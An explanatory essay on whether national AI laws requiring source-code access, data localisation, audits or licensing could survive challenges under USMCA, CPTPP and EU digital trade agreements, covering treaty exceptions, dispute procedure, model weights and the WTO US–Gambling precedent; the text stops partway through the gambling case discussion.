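# Public-policy exceptions in digital trade agreements as defences for AI laws

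## How a trade challenge to an AI law works

Digital trade agreements are treaties in which governments promise to limit what they demand of foreign software and data companies. Sometimes these promises make up a whole agreement, but more often they form the digital trade chapter of a broader trade agreement. The treaties also contain exceptions, under which a government may keep a law that breaks a promise if the law serves a public purpose, such as safety or privacy, and meets certain conditions.

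Governments have adopted or proposed laws that would require AI developers to keep data in the country, open their systems to inspectors, pay for audits, publish safety documents or wait for a licence. Another government could argue that such a law breaks a commitment in a trade agreement, and the government defending the law would then need to rely on one of the agreement's public-policy exceptions. No panel (the arbitrators who decide a trade dispute between governments) has yet ruled on an AI law, so we can only predict the outcome from treaty texts and from rulings on other subjects, such as online gambling and corn.

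The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) has applied since 1 July 2020. The Trans-Pacific agreement, or CPTPP, links Canada and Mexico with Japan, Australia, the United Kingdom and several other countries. The European Union has its own agreements with trading partners. All of these agreements build on the older rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), from which their drafters copied many of the exceptions.

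### What governments promise

USMCA's Chapter 19 is a good example of a digital trade chapter, and the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* gives its full text. Four of the chapter's commitments are relevant to AI.

The source-code clause bars a government from requiring a foreign owner to hand over or give access to its source code as a condition of selling or using the software in the country. If Mexico let an American company sell its chatbot only after a ministry had read the code, that would be a fairly plain breach. A regulator may still ask for code in a specific investigation.

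Under the data-flow clause, governments promise not to prohibit or restrict the transfer of information across borders for business. For example, a Toronto law firm that uses an AI assistant may send documents to a data centre in Virginia every time someone asks for a summary. A Canadian rule that kept such documents in Canada would restrict that transfer.

Under the computing-facilities clause, a government may not require companies to use or place servers in the country as a condition of doing business there. One such requirement would be a rule that let a foreign company sell an AI tutor to Mexican families only if the model ran on machines in Mexico.

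A government also has a duty not to discriminate, which means treating a foreign digital product (a program, text, image, video or recording made for sale and sent electronically) no worse than other similar products. When a company delivers a service online, the agreement's chapters on services and investment also apply. If Canada required safety tests for American image generators but exempted Canadian ones, the United States would have a straightforward complaint. A rule is much harder to judge if it doesn't mention nationality but applies only above a revenue threshold that no companies except American ones reach.

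Chapter 19's commitments on code, data and servers do not cover government purchasing, or information that a government holds or has others process for it. A ministry can therefore require its own chatbot to run on domestic servers. ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours strong digital trade rules, criticises this gap in *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago*, because all three countries have local storage rules and can use the gap to keep them.

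### From complaint to retaliation

Suppose Canada passed a law requiring developers of the most capable AI models to give a regulator their source code before release, and the United States objected. Chapter 31 of USMCA would govern the dispute. The chapter's text is in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, which uses the Canadian name for the treaty.

The United States would begin with a written request for consultations, naming the law and the legal basis of the complaint. It could do this before the law passed, because governments can also bring complaints about proposed measures. Talks must start within 30 days and stay confidential. Mexico could take part if it had a substantial interest.

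If the talks had not settled the matter 75 days after the request, the United States could ask for a panel. Canada could not block it, because the panel exists as soon as the request arrives. A panel normally has five members. The two governments try to agree on a chair, and if they cannot, one of them, drawn by lot, picks someone who is not its own citizen. Each government then chooses two of the other's citizens as panelists.

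Panelists need a background in international law, trade, trade disputes or another subject the agreement covers. The governments should make sure that someone on the panel knows any specialised area of law involved, but the panel may still have no one who understands how AI models work. It may seek outside technical advice only if both governments agree. It must consider requests from non-governmental groups in the disputing countries to submit written views. These submissions might be the main way for independent AI researchers to reach the panel.

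USTR's *Rules of Procedure for Chapter 31 (Dispute Settlement)* divides the burden of proof into two stages. (USTR is the Office of the United States Trade Representative, which handles trade negotiations and disputes for the US government.) The complaining government must first establish the breach. In the example, American lawyers would have to show that the Canadian law requires access to source code, that the software belongs to an American owner, and that access is a condition of selling or using it. If they failed, the claim would end there and Canada would not need an exception.

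If the United States succeeded, Canada would then have to prove that an exception applies. This usually means proving, among other things, that the law is necessary for its aim, under a test that WTO judges developed in earlier disputes. This burden could hurt defenders of AI laws, because evidence about the risks of new models is often limited. If the panel could not tell whether reading source code before release prevents any harm, the doubt would count against Canada. The two governments might also disagree about which stage an issue belongs to. For instance, the allowance for specific investigations could count as an exception, which Canada must prove, or as part of the definition of the promise, in which case the United States would have to show that the law falls outside the allowance.

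The panel has 150 days from the appointment of its last member to give the two governments an initial report, with up to 30 more in exceptional cases. The governments may comment on it, and the panel issues its final report 30 days after the initial one. Panelists decide by majority if they cannot agree. The report contains findings on the facts and on whether the law breaks the agreement, and recommendations only if both governments have asked for them.

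After a finding of breach, the governments have 45 days to settle. The Congressional Research Service (2020), the research arm of the US Congress, explained that they can choose their own terms even if the panel has made recommendations. Canada might amend the law, or keep it and offer compensation. If they reached no deal within 45 days, the United States could suspend trade benefits of equivalent effect, typically by raising tariffs on Canadian goods. It should first target the sector in dispute but may turn to others if that is impractical or ineffective, so an AI law could lead to tariffs on farm goods or cars. Canada could call the panel back if it thought the retaliation was manifestly excessive or that it had fixed the law.

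If every deadline is met, a dispute takes about eleven months to go from the first request to retaliation, including roughly seven from the request for a panel to its final report. In practice, disputes take longer. The case on Mexico's restrictions on genetically engineered corn has a 2023 case number, but the panel did not issue its final report until 20 December 2024, according to CBAN's *Excerpt from the Final Report* (2024), a summary from a Canadian network that campaigns on biotechnology.

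### What a ruling does to the law itself

A panel sends its report to the governments but cannot strike down a law. The law stays in force until the country's own institutions change it.

The United States wrote this separation into law when it joined USMCA. Under Section 102 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 116–113* (2020), which put the agreement into effect, a USMCA provision has no effect if it conflicts with federal law. A court may declare a state or local law invalid for inconsistency with USMCA only in a suit that the federal government brings for that purpose. No one else can base a claim or defence on the agreement in an American court.

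An AI company facing a fine in Illinois could not argue in its defence that the state's audit law breaks USMCA. The federal government could in principle sue Illinois on that ground, and an administration that disliked state AI laws would have that option. The lawsuit would be odd, because the government would have to argue that one of its own states had broken a US commitment to Canada and Mexico.

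Chapter 31 also bars each of the three countries from creating a right to sue another member's government in its own courts for breaking the agreement. An American developer that objected to a Canadian law would have to persuade USTR to take up the case.

### Who can bring a case

Only governments bring these disputes, so only a government that shares an agreement with the country that passed a law can challenge it. The United States belongs to USMCA but not to the CPTPP, so it can use USMCA's Chapter 19 against Canada and Mexico, but it cannot use the CPTPP to challenge a British or Australian AI law. Canada and Mexico belong to both. When a dispute arises under more than one agreement that the two governments share, the complaining government chooses the forum and must then stay with it.

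The only trade rules the United States and the European Union share are the WTO's. Those rules forbid some kinds of discrimination against foreign services, but they contain no source-code or data-flow clauses like those in the USMCA. The WTO's newer Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which 67 members have signed, has not filled this gap. ITIF points out that it neither bans data localisation nor guarantees free data flows.

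WTO enforcement has also weakened. The United States refused to approve new members of the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, to press for reform, and continued to refuse under President Biden, according to The Monitor, a Canadian policy magazine. Since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear appeals. A government that loses before a WTO panel can therefore keep the ruling from becoming binding by filing an appeal that nobody can decide. If the United States challenged the EU's AI Act and won before a panel, the EU could in theory block the ruling this way, and the United States could do the same in a case about its own laws.

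This map matters because most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are American. A foreign law aimed at the largest models will therefore mostly bind American companies, and the US government will have the strongest reason to complain. This leaves Canada and Mexico more exposed than Japan or the United Kingdom would be if they passed the same law. American states are less exposed because the source-code clause protects software with a foreign owner. A California or Illinois law that in practice reaches only American developers would give Canada and Mexico few grounds for a challenge.

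The dominance of American technology companies also makes the discrimination question harder. Steve Verheul, formerly Canada's chief trade negotiator, said that the United States regards policies aimed at big technology companies as discriminatory, and that it is difficult to design a policy that avoids the charge because so many of the largest companies are American (Karadeglija, 2026, *U.S. won’t drop digital issues in trade talks*, The Canadian Press). He was speaking about digital policy in general, but an AI law that applies only above a high threshold of computing power or revenue has the same problem.

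### Where USMCA stands

USMCA has a term of 16 years, with a joint review after six. At that review, on 1 July 2026, the United States did not agree to renew it in its current form. The agreement remains in force, according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026). The three countries must now hold a review every year until they all agree to an extension or the agreement expires on 1 July 2036, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026). Any of them can also leave on six months' written notice, regardless of the reviews.

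Canada and Mexico both want to renew the USMCA. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, met President Trump for just under 20 minutes on 18 November 2026 and afterwards described the talks between their countries as "two steps forward, one step back" (Percival, 2026, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*). USTR has begun preparing for the 2027 review and will take written comments until 12 January.

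The USMCA's digital trade commitments remain binding for now. *USMCA Joint Review Triggers Annual Reviews*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists dispute settlement among the things the July decision left unchanged. ICPA's *Digital Trade* (2026), a tracker for trade compliance professionals, had found neither a legally effective change to Chapter 19 nor a completed panel report under it by 18 October 2026. A panel hearing a challenge to an AI law would therefore probably be the first to rule on what Chapter 19's clauses mean, with only decisions under other chapters and other treaties as guidance.

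AI is already part of the debate over what a revised agreement should contain. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, urged USTR to drop the source-code protections and give regulators access to key information about AI models even without a formal investigation. Reuters' *Warren accuses AI firms of trying to curb oversight in trade accord* (2026) covers both her letter and the industry's requests. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents Google and Meta among others, had told USTR that forced disclosure of source code, algorithms, model weights and training data threatens "the cross-border supply of AI services".

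Chapter 19 does not mention model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Whether the source-code clause covers them is open to interpretation, and ICPA had found no formal proposal from the three governments to settle the question.

### How Canada's digital services tax ended

Trade pressure can also lead a government to withdraw a digital law without losing a case. Canada adopted a 3% digital services tax in 2024. Such taxes fall on technology companies with large user bases, such as Alphabet and Meta, and American business groups fought it fiercely. In June 2025 President Trump moved to cut off trade talks with Canada over the tax, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Canada Officially Rescinds Its Digital Tax As Part of New Budget* (2026). On 29 June, the day before the first payments were due, Canada announced that it would rescind the tax and halt collection.

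The repeal of Canada's digital services tax became law on 26 March 2026. Under section 126 of the Parliament of Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026), the repeal is treated as having taken effect on 20 June 2024, so legally the tax never applied after that date. Companies that had already paid receive refunds with interest, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Budget Implementation Act including provisions repealing Digital Services Tax Act*.

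No panel ruled on whether the tax broke USMCA, and the answer was far from obvious. Chapter 19 allows internal taxes on digital products if they comply with the rest of the agreement, so a panel would mainly have had to decide whether this tax discriminated against American companies. ITIF thinks it plainly did. Canada never got to argue otherwise before a panel. It gave up the tax in the hope of a wider trade deal, which had still not arrived more than a year later. When an opposition leader asked in September 2026 whether the government would reconsider, Carney answered "No", according to ICPA.

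This is only one case, and a tax may be easier to bargain away than a safety law with public support. Canada has resisted pressure over other digital measures. Carney cited American demands about rules that make streaming services promote Canadian content as one reason Canada ended trade talks in August 2026, though US officials dispute that those demands caused the breakdown.

That same month, the United States responded to Canada's holding out by putting 50% tariffs on certain Canadian products to "offset Canadian discrimination" against American commerce, according to the Congressional Research Service. It acted under Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, a domestic law that lets the president impose tariffs without a panel ruling. Canada could face similar tariffs over an AI law even if it had a sound defence for that law under Chapter 19.

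## What the exceptions say in CPTPP, USMCA and EU agreements

A government defending an AI law before a panel needs an exception that covers the obligation the law breaches. A public policy objective exception excuses only breaches of the article that contains it. The general exceptions apply across whole chapters, but only for a short list of purposes.

The CPTPP and USMCA both include an exception for public policy objectives in their data-flow clauses but not in their source-code clauses. A government that restricts data transfers can therefore defend the restriction by citing any legitimate policy aim. If it demands source code, it must show either that the source-code clause does not cover the demand or that the general exceptions apply. The EU's newest agreements give regulators much more freedom to inspect source code.

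| Promise | CPTPP | USMCA | EU–Singapore and EU–Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free flow of data | Public policy objective exception | Public policy objective exception with stricter conditions | Public policy objective exception that lists safe and trustworthy AI |
| No forced local servers | Public policy objective exception | General exceptions only | Same exception as for data flows |
| No forced access to source code | Clause covers only mass-market software and leaves out critical infrastructure; otherwise general exceptions | Allowance for specific investigations; otherwise general exceptions | Broad allowance for regulators, before or after sale; otherwise general exceptions |
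| Equal treatment of digital products | General exceptions only | General exceptions only | No such clause |

The essential security exception is a further defence for every promise in the table.

### Data transfers and servers

The CPTPP's clauses on data flows (Article 14.11) and computing facilities (Article 14.13) contain nearly identical exceptions. A government may depart from either clause to achieve a "legitimate public policy objective" if it meets two conditions. It must not apply its law in a way that amounts to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The law must also restrict transfers, or the location of servers, no more than the objective requires.

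The treaty does not define a legitimate public policy objective, which helps the defending government. Suppose Australia required companies that sell AI tutors to keep pupils' records on Australian servers, so that schools would not lose them if a foreign government cut off access. The general exceptions do not list continuity of schooling as a purpose, but Australia could still argue that it is a legitimate objective. The outcome would then depend on whether the rule discriminates and whether a less restrictive rule, such as requiring a backup copy in Australia, would be enough.

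USMCA's Article 19.11(2) has a similar exception for data flows, but its test is stricter. The law itself must be "necessary" to achieve the objective, and its restrictions must be no greater than "necessary". Under the CPTPP, the law need only be adopted or maintained "to achieve" the objective, with restrictions no greater than "required".

It is unclear how much "required" differs from "necessary". WTO judges have built a demanding test around "necessary", which they applied to online services in the US gambling case. A government relying on the CPTPP could argue that the drafters chose "required" to avoid that test. The argument has some force because the CPTPP uses "necessary" in the general exceptions it borrows from the WTO. But a panel would probably treat the two words alike when deciding whether a lighter restriction would work, because "no greater than required" is ordinary wording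 for that test and WTO judges also apply it under "necessary". USMCA's extra "necessary" at the start of the exception may matter more, because it lets a panel ask whether the law achieves enough to justify any restriction at all.

USMCA also has a footnote that the CPTPP lacks. Under it, a law fails the conditions of the exception if it treats data transfers differently "solely on the basis that they are cross-border" and this worsens the competitive position of another member's service suppliers. Suppose Mexico let hospitals send patient scans to any AI service inside Mexico but to none outside it. The law would treat transfers differently only because they crossed the border, and American companies would lose business, so Mexico could not use the exception, however serious its privacy concerns were. If Mexico instead barred transfers to any data centre, Mexican or foreign, that lacked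 a particular security certificate, it would have a much better chance of meeting the conditions.

The footnote applies only to the exception in Article 19.11(2). Mexico could still try to defend its hospital rule under the general exceptions, for instance as a way to enforce its privacy law. The United States might reply that the specific exception should prevail over the general ones. But the general exceptions apply to all of Chapter 19, and the text does not exclude data flows from them.

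The computing-facilities clause in USMCA, Article 19.12, is a single sentence with no exception. The public policy exception in Article 19.11 does not apply to it, because that exception covers only breaches of "this Article". Canada belongs to both USMCA and CPTPP. If it required AI tutors to run on Canadian servers, it could defend the rule against Japan under CPTPP with any legitimate policy objective, but against the United States it would need a ground in USMCA's general exceptions.

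### What the general exceptions cover

The general exceptions are in Article 32.1 of USMCA (International Trade Administration, *Exceptions and General Provisions*) and Article 29.1 of the CPTPP (Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *Exceptions and General Provisions*). For digital trade, both treaties incorporate paragraphs (a), (b) and (c) of GATS Article XIV, which lists the general exceptions in the WTO's agreement on trade in services.

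Paragraph (a) permits measures necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order. A ban on apps that turn photographs of real people into sexual images could fall under public morals. A GATS footnote sets a higher threshold for public order, which can be invoked only when there is a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to one of society's fundamental interests.

Paragraph (b) permits measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. It is the natural defence for laws meant to stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons, and for safety rules on medical chatbots.

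Paragraph (c) permits measures necessary to secure compliance with other laws that are consistent with the agreement. Its examples include laws on fraud, the privacy of personal data, and safety. Other kinds of law can also qualify, so a government could rely on this paragraph to enforce a competition or anti-discrimination law.

Safety appears only in paragraph (c), so a government cannot plead it by itself. The government must identify a safety law and show that the disputed measure helps to enforce it. For example, Canada might forbid chatbots from encouraging self-harm in children, and require developers to hand over source code so that a regulator could check compliance. The ban would be the underlying law, and the code requirement would help to enforce it. Canada could not treat the code requirement as the underlying law too, because that law must not break the agreement. A government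 might therefore have difficulty defending an AI statute made up entirely of disclosure duties under paragraph (c), though it could still rely on the exception for life and health.

The closed list leaves out many reasons that governments give for regulating AI. Protecting jobs, building a domestic industry and reducing dependence on foreign companies are not grounds in themselves. A government with one of these aims would need to connect it to public order, health or an existing law. A government that says its law promotes "trustworthy AI" would also need to explain which listed interest the law protects.

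The two treaties also leave out the GATS grounds that concern taxes, which they cover in a separate article. They do not apply the general exceptions for trade in goods to digital trade either, including the one for measures to conserve natural resources. In both treaties, paragraph (b) covers environmental measures that protect life or health, so it could cover a limit on the water that AI data centres use. The government would need to show a danger to people, animals or plants, and a water shortage alone would not be enough.

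Both treaties incorporate paragraphs (a) to (c) without mentioning the chapeau, the opening paragraph that forbids arbitrary discrimination and disguised restrictions on trade. A defending government could therefore argue that it need not satisfy the chapeau. This argument would probably fail, because the paragraphs only list measures, and the permission to adopt those measures is in the chapeau, in the same sentence as the conditions.

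A government could make a better argument that it need not prove the "sufficiently serious" threat required by the public-order footnote. Both treaties expressly import the GATS footnotes when they apply the exceptions to state-owned enterprises, but do not mention the footnotes when they apply the exceptions to digital trade. A panel might still read the footnote as part of what public order means.

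In one area, USMCA's members have settled in advance which ground applies. According to the International Trade Administration's text, they agreed in an annex to Chapter 19 that measures necessary to protect against online sex trafficking, sexual exploitation of children and prostitution are necessary to protect public morals. They gave a 2017 American statute as an example. A government defending a law that made image generators block sexual images of children would not have to argue which ground applies, though it might still have to show that the law was necessary to protect against their sexual exploitation. The three governments could do the same for AI safety by listing an AI statute in a similar annex, and then no one would have to persuade a panel that it qualified.

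### Exceptions for particular groups and industries

Some narrower exceptions could also protect AI laws. USMCA lets a government take measures that it "deems necessary" to fulfil its legal obligations to Indigenous peoples, as long as it does not use them to discriminate arbitrarily or as disguised protection. If Canada had a legal duty to keep a First Nation's health records under that nation's control, it could perhaps require an AI company to store them in Canada, even though Article 19.12 has no exception of its own. Because of the word "deems", Canada would have considerable discretion to decide what is necessary. The CPTPP has a comparable exception for measures that New Zealand adopts in favour of Māori.

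Canada also has an exemption for cultural industries such as publishing, film, music and broadcasting. It could use this to defend a limit on AI-generated songs on Canadian radio. The exemption would not protect it from retaliation, because USMCA lets the United States respond with a measure of equivalent commercial effect.

CPTPP countries can also protect some laws by listing them in a schedule of reservations. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, noted in its analysis of the original Trans-Pacific text that these reservations apply to several of the e-commerce commitments, including those on servers and source code. A country with a suitable reservation would not need an exception. Most countries wrote their schedules before anyone was regulating general-purpose AI, so a new AI law would be covered only if it fell within a broad reservation, such as one for a whole service sector.

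### Source code

USMCA's source-code clause, Article 19.16, protects both source code and "an algorithm expressed in that source code". Regulators and courts may still require access for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding. The government must have safeguards against unauthorised disclosure, and the company does not lose trade-secret protection by handing over the code.

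Unlike a public policy objective exception, this allowance depends on what prompts the request. A regulator that suspects a hiring program of rejecting older applicants can ask for the code without proving that access is necessary. But because the allowance is for a "specific" investigation or inspection, it may not let the regulator demand the code of every hiring program before it goes on sale, even for an excellent reason. Whether a routine audit qualifies is an open question that will matter for Illinois's audit law.

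A government that cannot use the allowance must turn to the general exceptions. Canada might, for example, adopt two rules to stop AI systems from treating people unfairly. One bars companies from sending loan applications to foreign AI services that have not tested for bias. The other requires AI companies to submit their source code before sale. Canada could defend the transfer rule under the allowance by arguing that fairness in lending is a legitimate public policy objective. To defend the code rule under the general exceptions, it would have to point to a law against discrimination, show that the law was consistent with USMCA, and prove that reading the code was necessary to enforce it. A panel might well ask why the regulator could not test the finished system with sample applications.

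The CPTPP's source-code clause, Article 14.17, covers only "mass-market software" and products that contain it, and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. These limits are part of the obligation rather than exceptions to it, so the complaining government would probably have to show that the software falls within them.

The treaty defines neither term. Mass-market software normally means a product that a company sells to many customers in the same form. A chatbot subscription that anyone can buy would almost certainly qualify, while a fraud detector built for one bank would not. A frontier model sold mainly to businesses, which then adapt it, is harder to classify. The complaining government would stress that every customer uses the same underlying model. The defending government could reply that these are negotiated business services and the finished products differ from customer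 to customer.

The critical-infrastructure exclusion is similarly difficult to apply, because one model can have many uses. If Japan demanded the code of AI systems that control its power grid, the exclusion would cover that demand. It would be hard to justify using the exclusion to demand the code of a general chatbot sold to the public just because an electricity company also uses it. The exclusion refers to software "used for" critical infrastructure, so a panel would probably apply it to that use and not to every copy of the program. A government relying on the exclusion should therefore write its law around particular uses.

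Unlike USMCA, the CPTPP's source code clause does not expressly allow regulators to demand code for an investigation. A regulator could argue that it does not need express permission, because a one-off request during an investigation is not a condition of selling the software. If a panel disagreed, the government could rely only on the general exceptions or the essential security exception. The clause does let a government require changes to source code so that software complies with the law, so Australia could order a company to fix a dangerous fault without first demanding to read its code.

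No provision in the CPTPP's digital trade chapter deals specifically with AI. The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council, a network of regional trade experts, has suggested turning that chapter into a digital economy chapter that also covers cloud computing, data sharing and AI governance (PECC, 2025).

### Are model weights source code?

The source-code clause plainly covers the programs that engineers write to train and run an AI model, but it is much less clear whether it covers the weights that the model learns in training. A language model's code sets out a series of operations, such as turning a user's words into numbers and multiplying those numbers by the weights, layer after layer. The weights are usually stored in separate files that no programmer wrote.

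USMCA defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". A government that wanted to protect a trained model's weights could argue that they are part of its steps. The same code gives different answers with different weights, and nonsense with random ones. The government could also argue that the clause exists to protect companies' most valuable secrets, and that the weights may be worth more to a thief than the code.

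However, the clause protects only an algorithm "expressed in that source code". The code expresses the instruction to multiply by the weights, but their values are in another file. Saying that the code expresses those values would be a bit like saying that a spreadsheet's formulas express the figures someone later types into it. The drafters could also have protected data or parameters, but did not. A panel would therefore probably find that weights fall outside the clause, although the value of the secret could make it hesitate.

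CCIA, which represents technology companies, urged USTR in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2025) to negotiate an AI annex to USMCA in which the three governments would promise not to require disclosure of model weights as a condition of marketing an AI application. Another part of the request refers to whether "a model's weights or source code are open or closed", wording that seems to treat the two as different things.

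The request gives a defending government a good debating point that the existing promise does not cover weights, since companies would have less need for a new one if it did. But it is weak legal evidence, because a trade association's request does not show what three governments meant when they signed the treaty. Lawyers also often ask for express wording to remove doubt. CCIA wanted the annex to "confirm" that the digital trade chapter and other core rules apply to AI systems, which suggests it thinks they already do.

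If the source-code clause does not cover weights, a government could require their delivery as a condition of sale without needing an exception. Its regulator would still have to run the model, and the clause would apply if it demanded the developer's own software for this. The weights would also lack the clause's safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. Companies are reasonably concerned about this, because anyone who stole the weights from a regulator could have most of what they needed to copy the model.

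The CPTPP and the EU's recent agreements protect "source code" but, unlike USMCA, do not mention algorithms, so the case that they cover model weights is weaker. Whichever agreement applies, a regulator that only wanted to question a model and study its answers would need neither the code nor the weights.

### The EU's agreements

The CPTPP and USMCA protect cross-border data transfers in general, while the EU lists the restrictions that a government may not impose, such as a requirement to store or process data locally. A government does not need an exception for a restriction that is not on the list. The EU's 2020 agreement with the United Kingdom lists four banned restrictions, as the text published by the law firm Travers Smith shows. The data-flow article has no exception for public policy objectives, so a government that imposed one of the four would need the agreement's general exceptions.

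The EU's agreement with New Zealand uses much the same list and also relies on the general exceptions, but panels interpreting those exceptions must take account of how digital technology evolves. Japan's 2019 agreement with the EU left data flows for later. A protocol that took effect in July 2024 added a list of banned restrictions and an exception for public policy objectives.

The EU has since begun signing agreements that deal only with digital trade. The first, with Singapore, took effect on 1 February 2026, according to *Canada’s First Digital Trade Agreement* (Geist, 2026). The EU signed the second, with South Korea, on 10 June 2026, as *EU and South Korea deepen ties with digital pact to bolster trade* (Reuters, 2026) reported.

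A footnote to the data-flow exception in the European Union's *Agreement on digital trade* with Singapore lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" as an example of a legitimate public policy objective, alongside online safety and cybersecurity. The data-flow exception in the Korean text, published in the Council of the European Union's *Agreement on Digital Trade* (2025), includes the same phrase. Both lists are open-ended and allow for similar objectives as technology changes.

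For data rules, this mention probably changes little. A panel would probably have accepted safe AI as a legitimate goal without it, and the government must still meet the harder conditions of avoiding arbitrary discrimination and restricting transfers no more than necessary. Panels must also interpret legitimate objectives "in an objective manner", so a government cannot justify protecting its own cloud companies merely by calling a law "trustworthy AI". The mention does mean that the government need not defend AI safety as a matter of public order or health, as it would have to under the GATS grounds.

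The phrase matters more for source code. Article 11 of both agreements preserves the right of regulators, courts, law enforcement and conformity assessment bodies (organisations that check whether products meet legal requirements) to obtain code for an investigation, inspection or examination. They may do so before or after the software goes on sale, to secure compliance with laws that pursue legitimate public policy objectives. Under a footnote, these objectives may include those listed for data flows, and therefore safe and trustworthy AI.

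A regulator that uses this right needs a law with a legitimate aim, one of the listed purposes and safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. It does not have to prove that access is necessary. A Korean regulator that wanted to inspect a European company's code before it released a new model would be in a far stronger position than a Canadian regulator that asked the same of an American company under USMCA.

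The EU gradually widened the exceptions to its source-code clause. In the Japan agreement, the clause made exceptions for courts, competition authorities and the enforcement of intellectual property, and otherwise relied on the general exceptions. The UK agreement added an exception for regulators that enforce online safety laws. The New Zealand agreement lets regulators examine code before or after sale to check compliance with any law, including laws against discrimination and bias.

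Some campaigners think even the newer wording is too weak. EDRi (2025), a network of European digital-rights groups, argued that the source-code bans could severely limit the EU's ability to audit AI systems despite the allowances for public authorities. The European consumer organisation BEUC warned in *Key points on EU Singapore Digital Trade Agreement* (2025) that the bans could obstruct investigations into fraud and security flaws.

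Article 11 covers inspections by public authorities and by private bodies that assess products under powers delegated by a government, which resolves much of this criticism. The criticism is stronger for those it does not cover, such as university researchers, journalists and trade unions. If the EU required a Singaporean company to open its code to independent researchers as a condition of sale, the EU would probably have to rely on the general exceptions.

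Unlike the Singapore agreement, the Korean agreement bans governments from requiring their approval before data goes to the other side. This could have caused problems for laws that require approval of an AI system before release, so a footnote explains that governments may still require certification or conformity assessment of technology products, "including Artificial Intelligence", before their sale or use. The certification must serve cybersecurity or enforce laws consistent with the agreement.

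Both agreements also have a strong defence for privacy laws. The Singapore text allows data protection measures that a government "deems appropriate", including rules on sending personal data abroad, as long as its law provides a generally available way to transfer the data. The Korean text is similar but leaves out "deems appropriate". The EU could use this defence for a limit on sending Europeans' medical records abroad to train an AI model, and would not have to show that the limit was necessary.

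The "right to regulate" article in each agreement probably adds little. It reaffirms the governments' right to pursue aims such as safety and consumer protection, but it does not excuse a breach of any commitment. A post on a trade-law blog, *The EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement* (2024), doubted that such provisions have much impact. A panel might use the article to support a generous reading of an exception, but a government is unlikely to win with it alone.

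The Singapore and Korea agreements take their general exceptions from each country's older free trade agreement with the EU. They include the exceptions for goods as well as those for services, so they provide somewhat more grounds than the CPTPP and USMCA do for digital trade.

The EU concluded negotiations on a third digital trade agreement, with Canada, on 30 October 2026. Lawyers must still review and translate the text before it goes to the Council and the European Parliament, according to the European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026). Geist, a Canadian law professor, thinks the text is unlikely to appear for months but expects it to follow the EU's model.

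Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement* (2026) gives examples of areas in which Canada keeps its ability to regulate, including privacy, culture, cybersecurity and national security. AI is not among them, but this omission means little because the list is illustrative and the AI wording in the Singapore and Korea agreements is in footnotes that a short summary could easily omit.

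If the agreement follows those two, a Canadian regulator could inspect a French developer's source code before release without proving that the inspection was necessary. The United States could still bring a complaint against Canada under USMCA, which has a narrower allowance.

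## The US online gambling case and the test it set

The WTO's Appellate Body first interpreted GATS Article XIV in *US–Gambling*, a dispute over American laws against online betting. A panel judging an AI law under the CPTPP or USMCA would probably start from this ruling, because both treaties borrow from that article and the American laws, like the AI law, restricted an online service.

In *United States – Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* (2005), the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the US laws were necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order. But the United States lost because it could not show that the laws applied equally to American companies taking bets on horse races. WTO members adopted the report on 20 April 2005.

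### Antigua's complaint

Antigua and Barbuda has fewer than 100,000 people. In 2001 it had 93 licensed gambling organisations with 1,900 employees, and online gambling was its largest employer after tourism, according to *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute* (Wohl, 2009).

In 1998 American prosecutors charged 21 US citizens connected to offshore betting sites. One of them, Jay Cohen, ran a sports-betting company from Antigua. He returned to the United States to contest the charges, lost, and was sentenced to 21 months in prison. Mark Mendel, a lawyer in Texas, heard about the case, read through WTO documents and concluded that the United States had broken its trade commitments. Antigua's prime minister hired him, and Antigua began the WTO dispute in March 2003.

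Antigua first attacked the "total prohibition" that American state and federal laws created between them. The panel and the Appellate Body both held that it had to challenge particular laws instead. The Appellate Body also dropped eight state laws from the case, because Antigua had not properly explained how each one broke the agreement. That left three federal statutes:

- The Wire Act makes it a crime for a betting business to use wire communications to send certain bets, or information that helps people place them, across state or national borders.
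- The Travel Act makes it a crime to use the mail or other interstate or foreign facilities to carry on certain unlawful activities, including a gambling business that breaks state law.
- The Illegal Gambling Business Act covers larger gambling businesses that break state law. They must involve at least five people and either run for more than 30 days or take $2,000 in a single day.

### A promise the United States did not know it had made

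Under the GATS, each government lists the service sectors it is opening to foreign companies, along with any limits it wants to keep. The American list included "Other recreational services (except sporting)". For limits on cross-border supply, the United States wrote "None", which committed it to full access.

The entry did not mention gambling, and the United States argued that "sporting" included it. The panel consulted 13 dictionary definitions and decided that the word did not cover gambling. The Appellate Body found this approach too mechanical, since some of the dictionaries did connect the word with betting, but it used the negotiating history to reach the same result. The American entry closely followed the negotiators' standard list of sectors, which was tied to a United Nations classification that puts gambling under "other recreational services" rather than "sporting services".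 Drafts of the American list carried a note saying that its entries matched the standard list unless it specifically said otherwise.

The United States argued that it would never knowingly have made such a commitment. According to Wohl, the panel had "some sympathy" but held that a commitment's meaning depends on what the parties jointly intended, as shown by the text, not on what one government privately expected. A government defending an AI law would probably do no better by arguing that its negotiators didn't know about chatbots when they made the commitment.

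### Why a ban counts as a quota of zero

A government that has promised full access to a sector may not impose the restrictions listed in GATS Article XVI. These include limits on the number of suppliers "in the form of numerical quotas" and similar limits on the total quantity of services.

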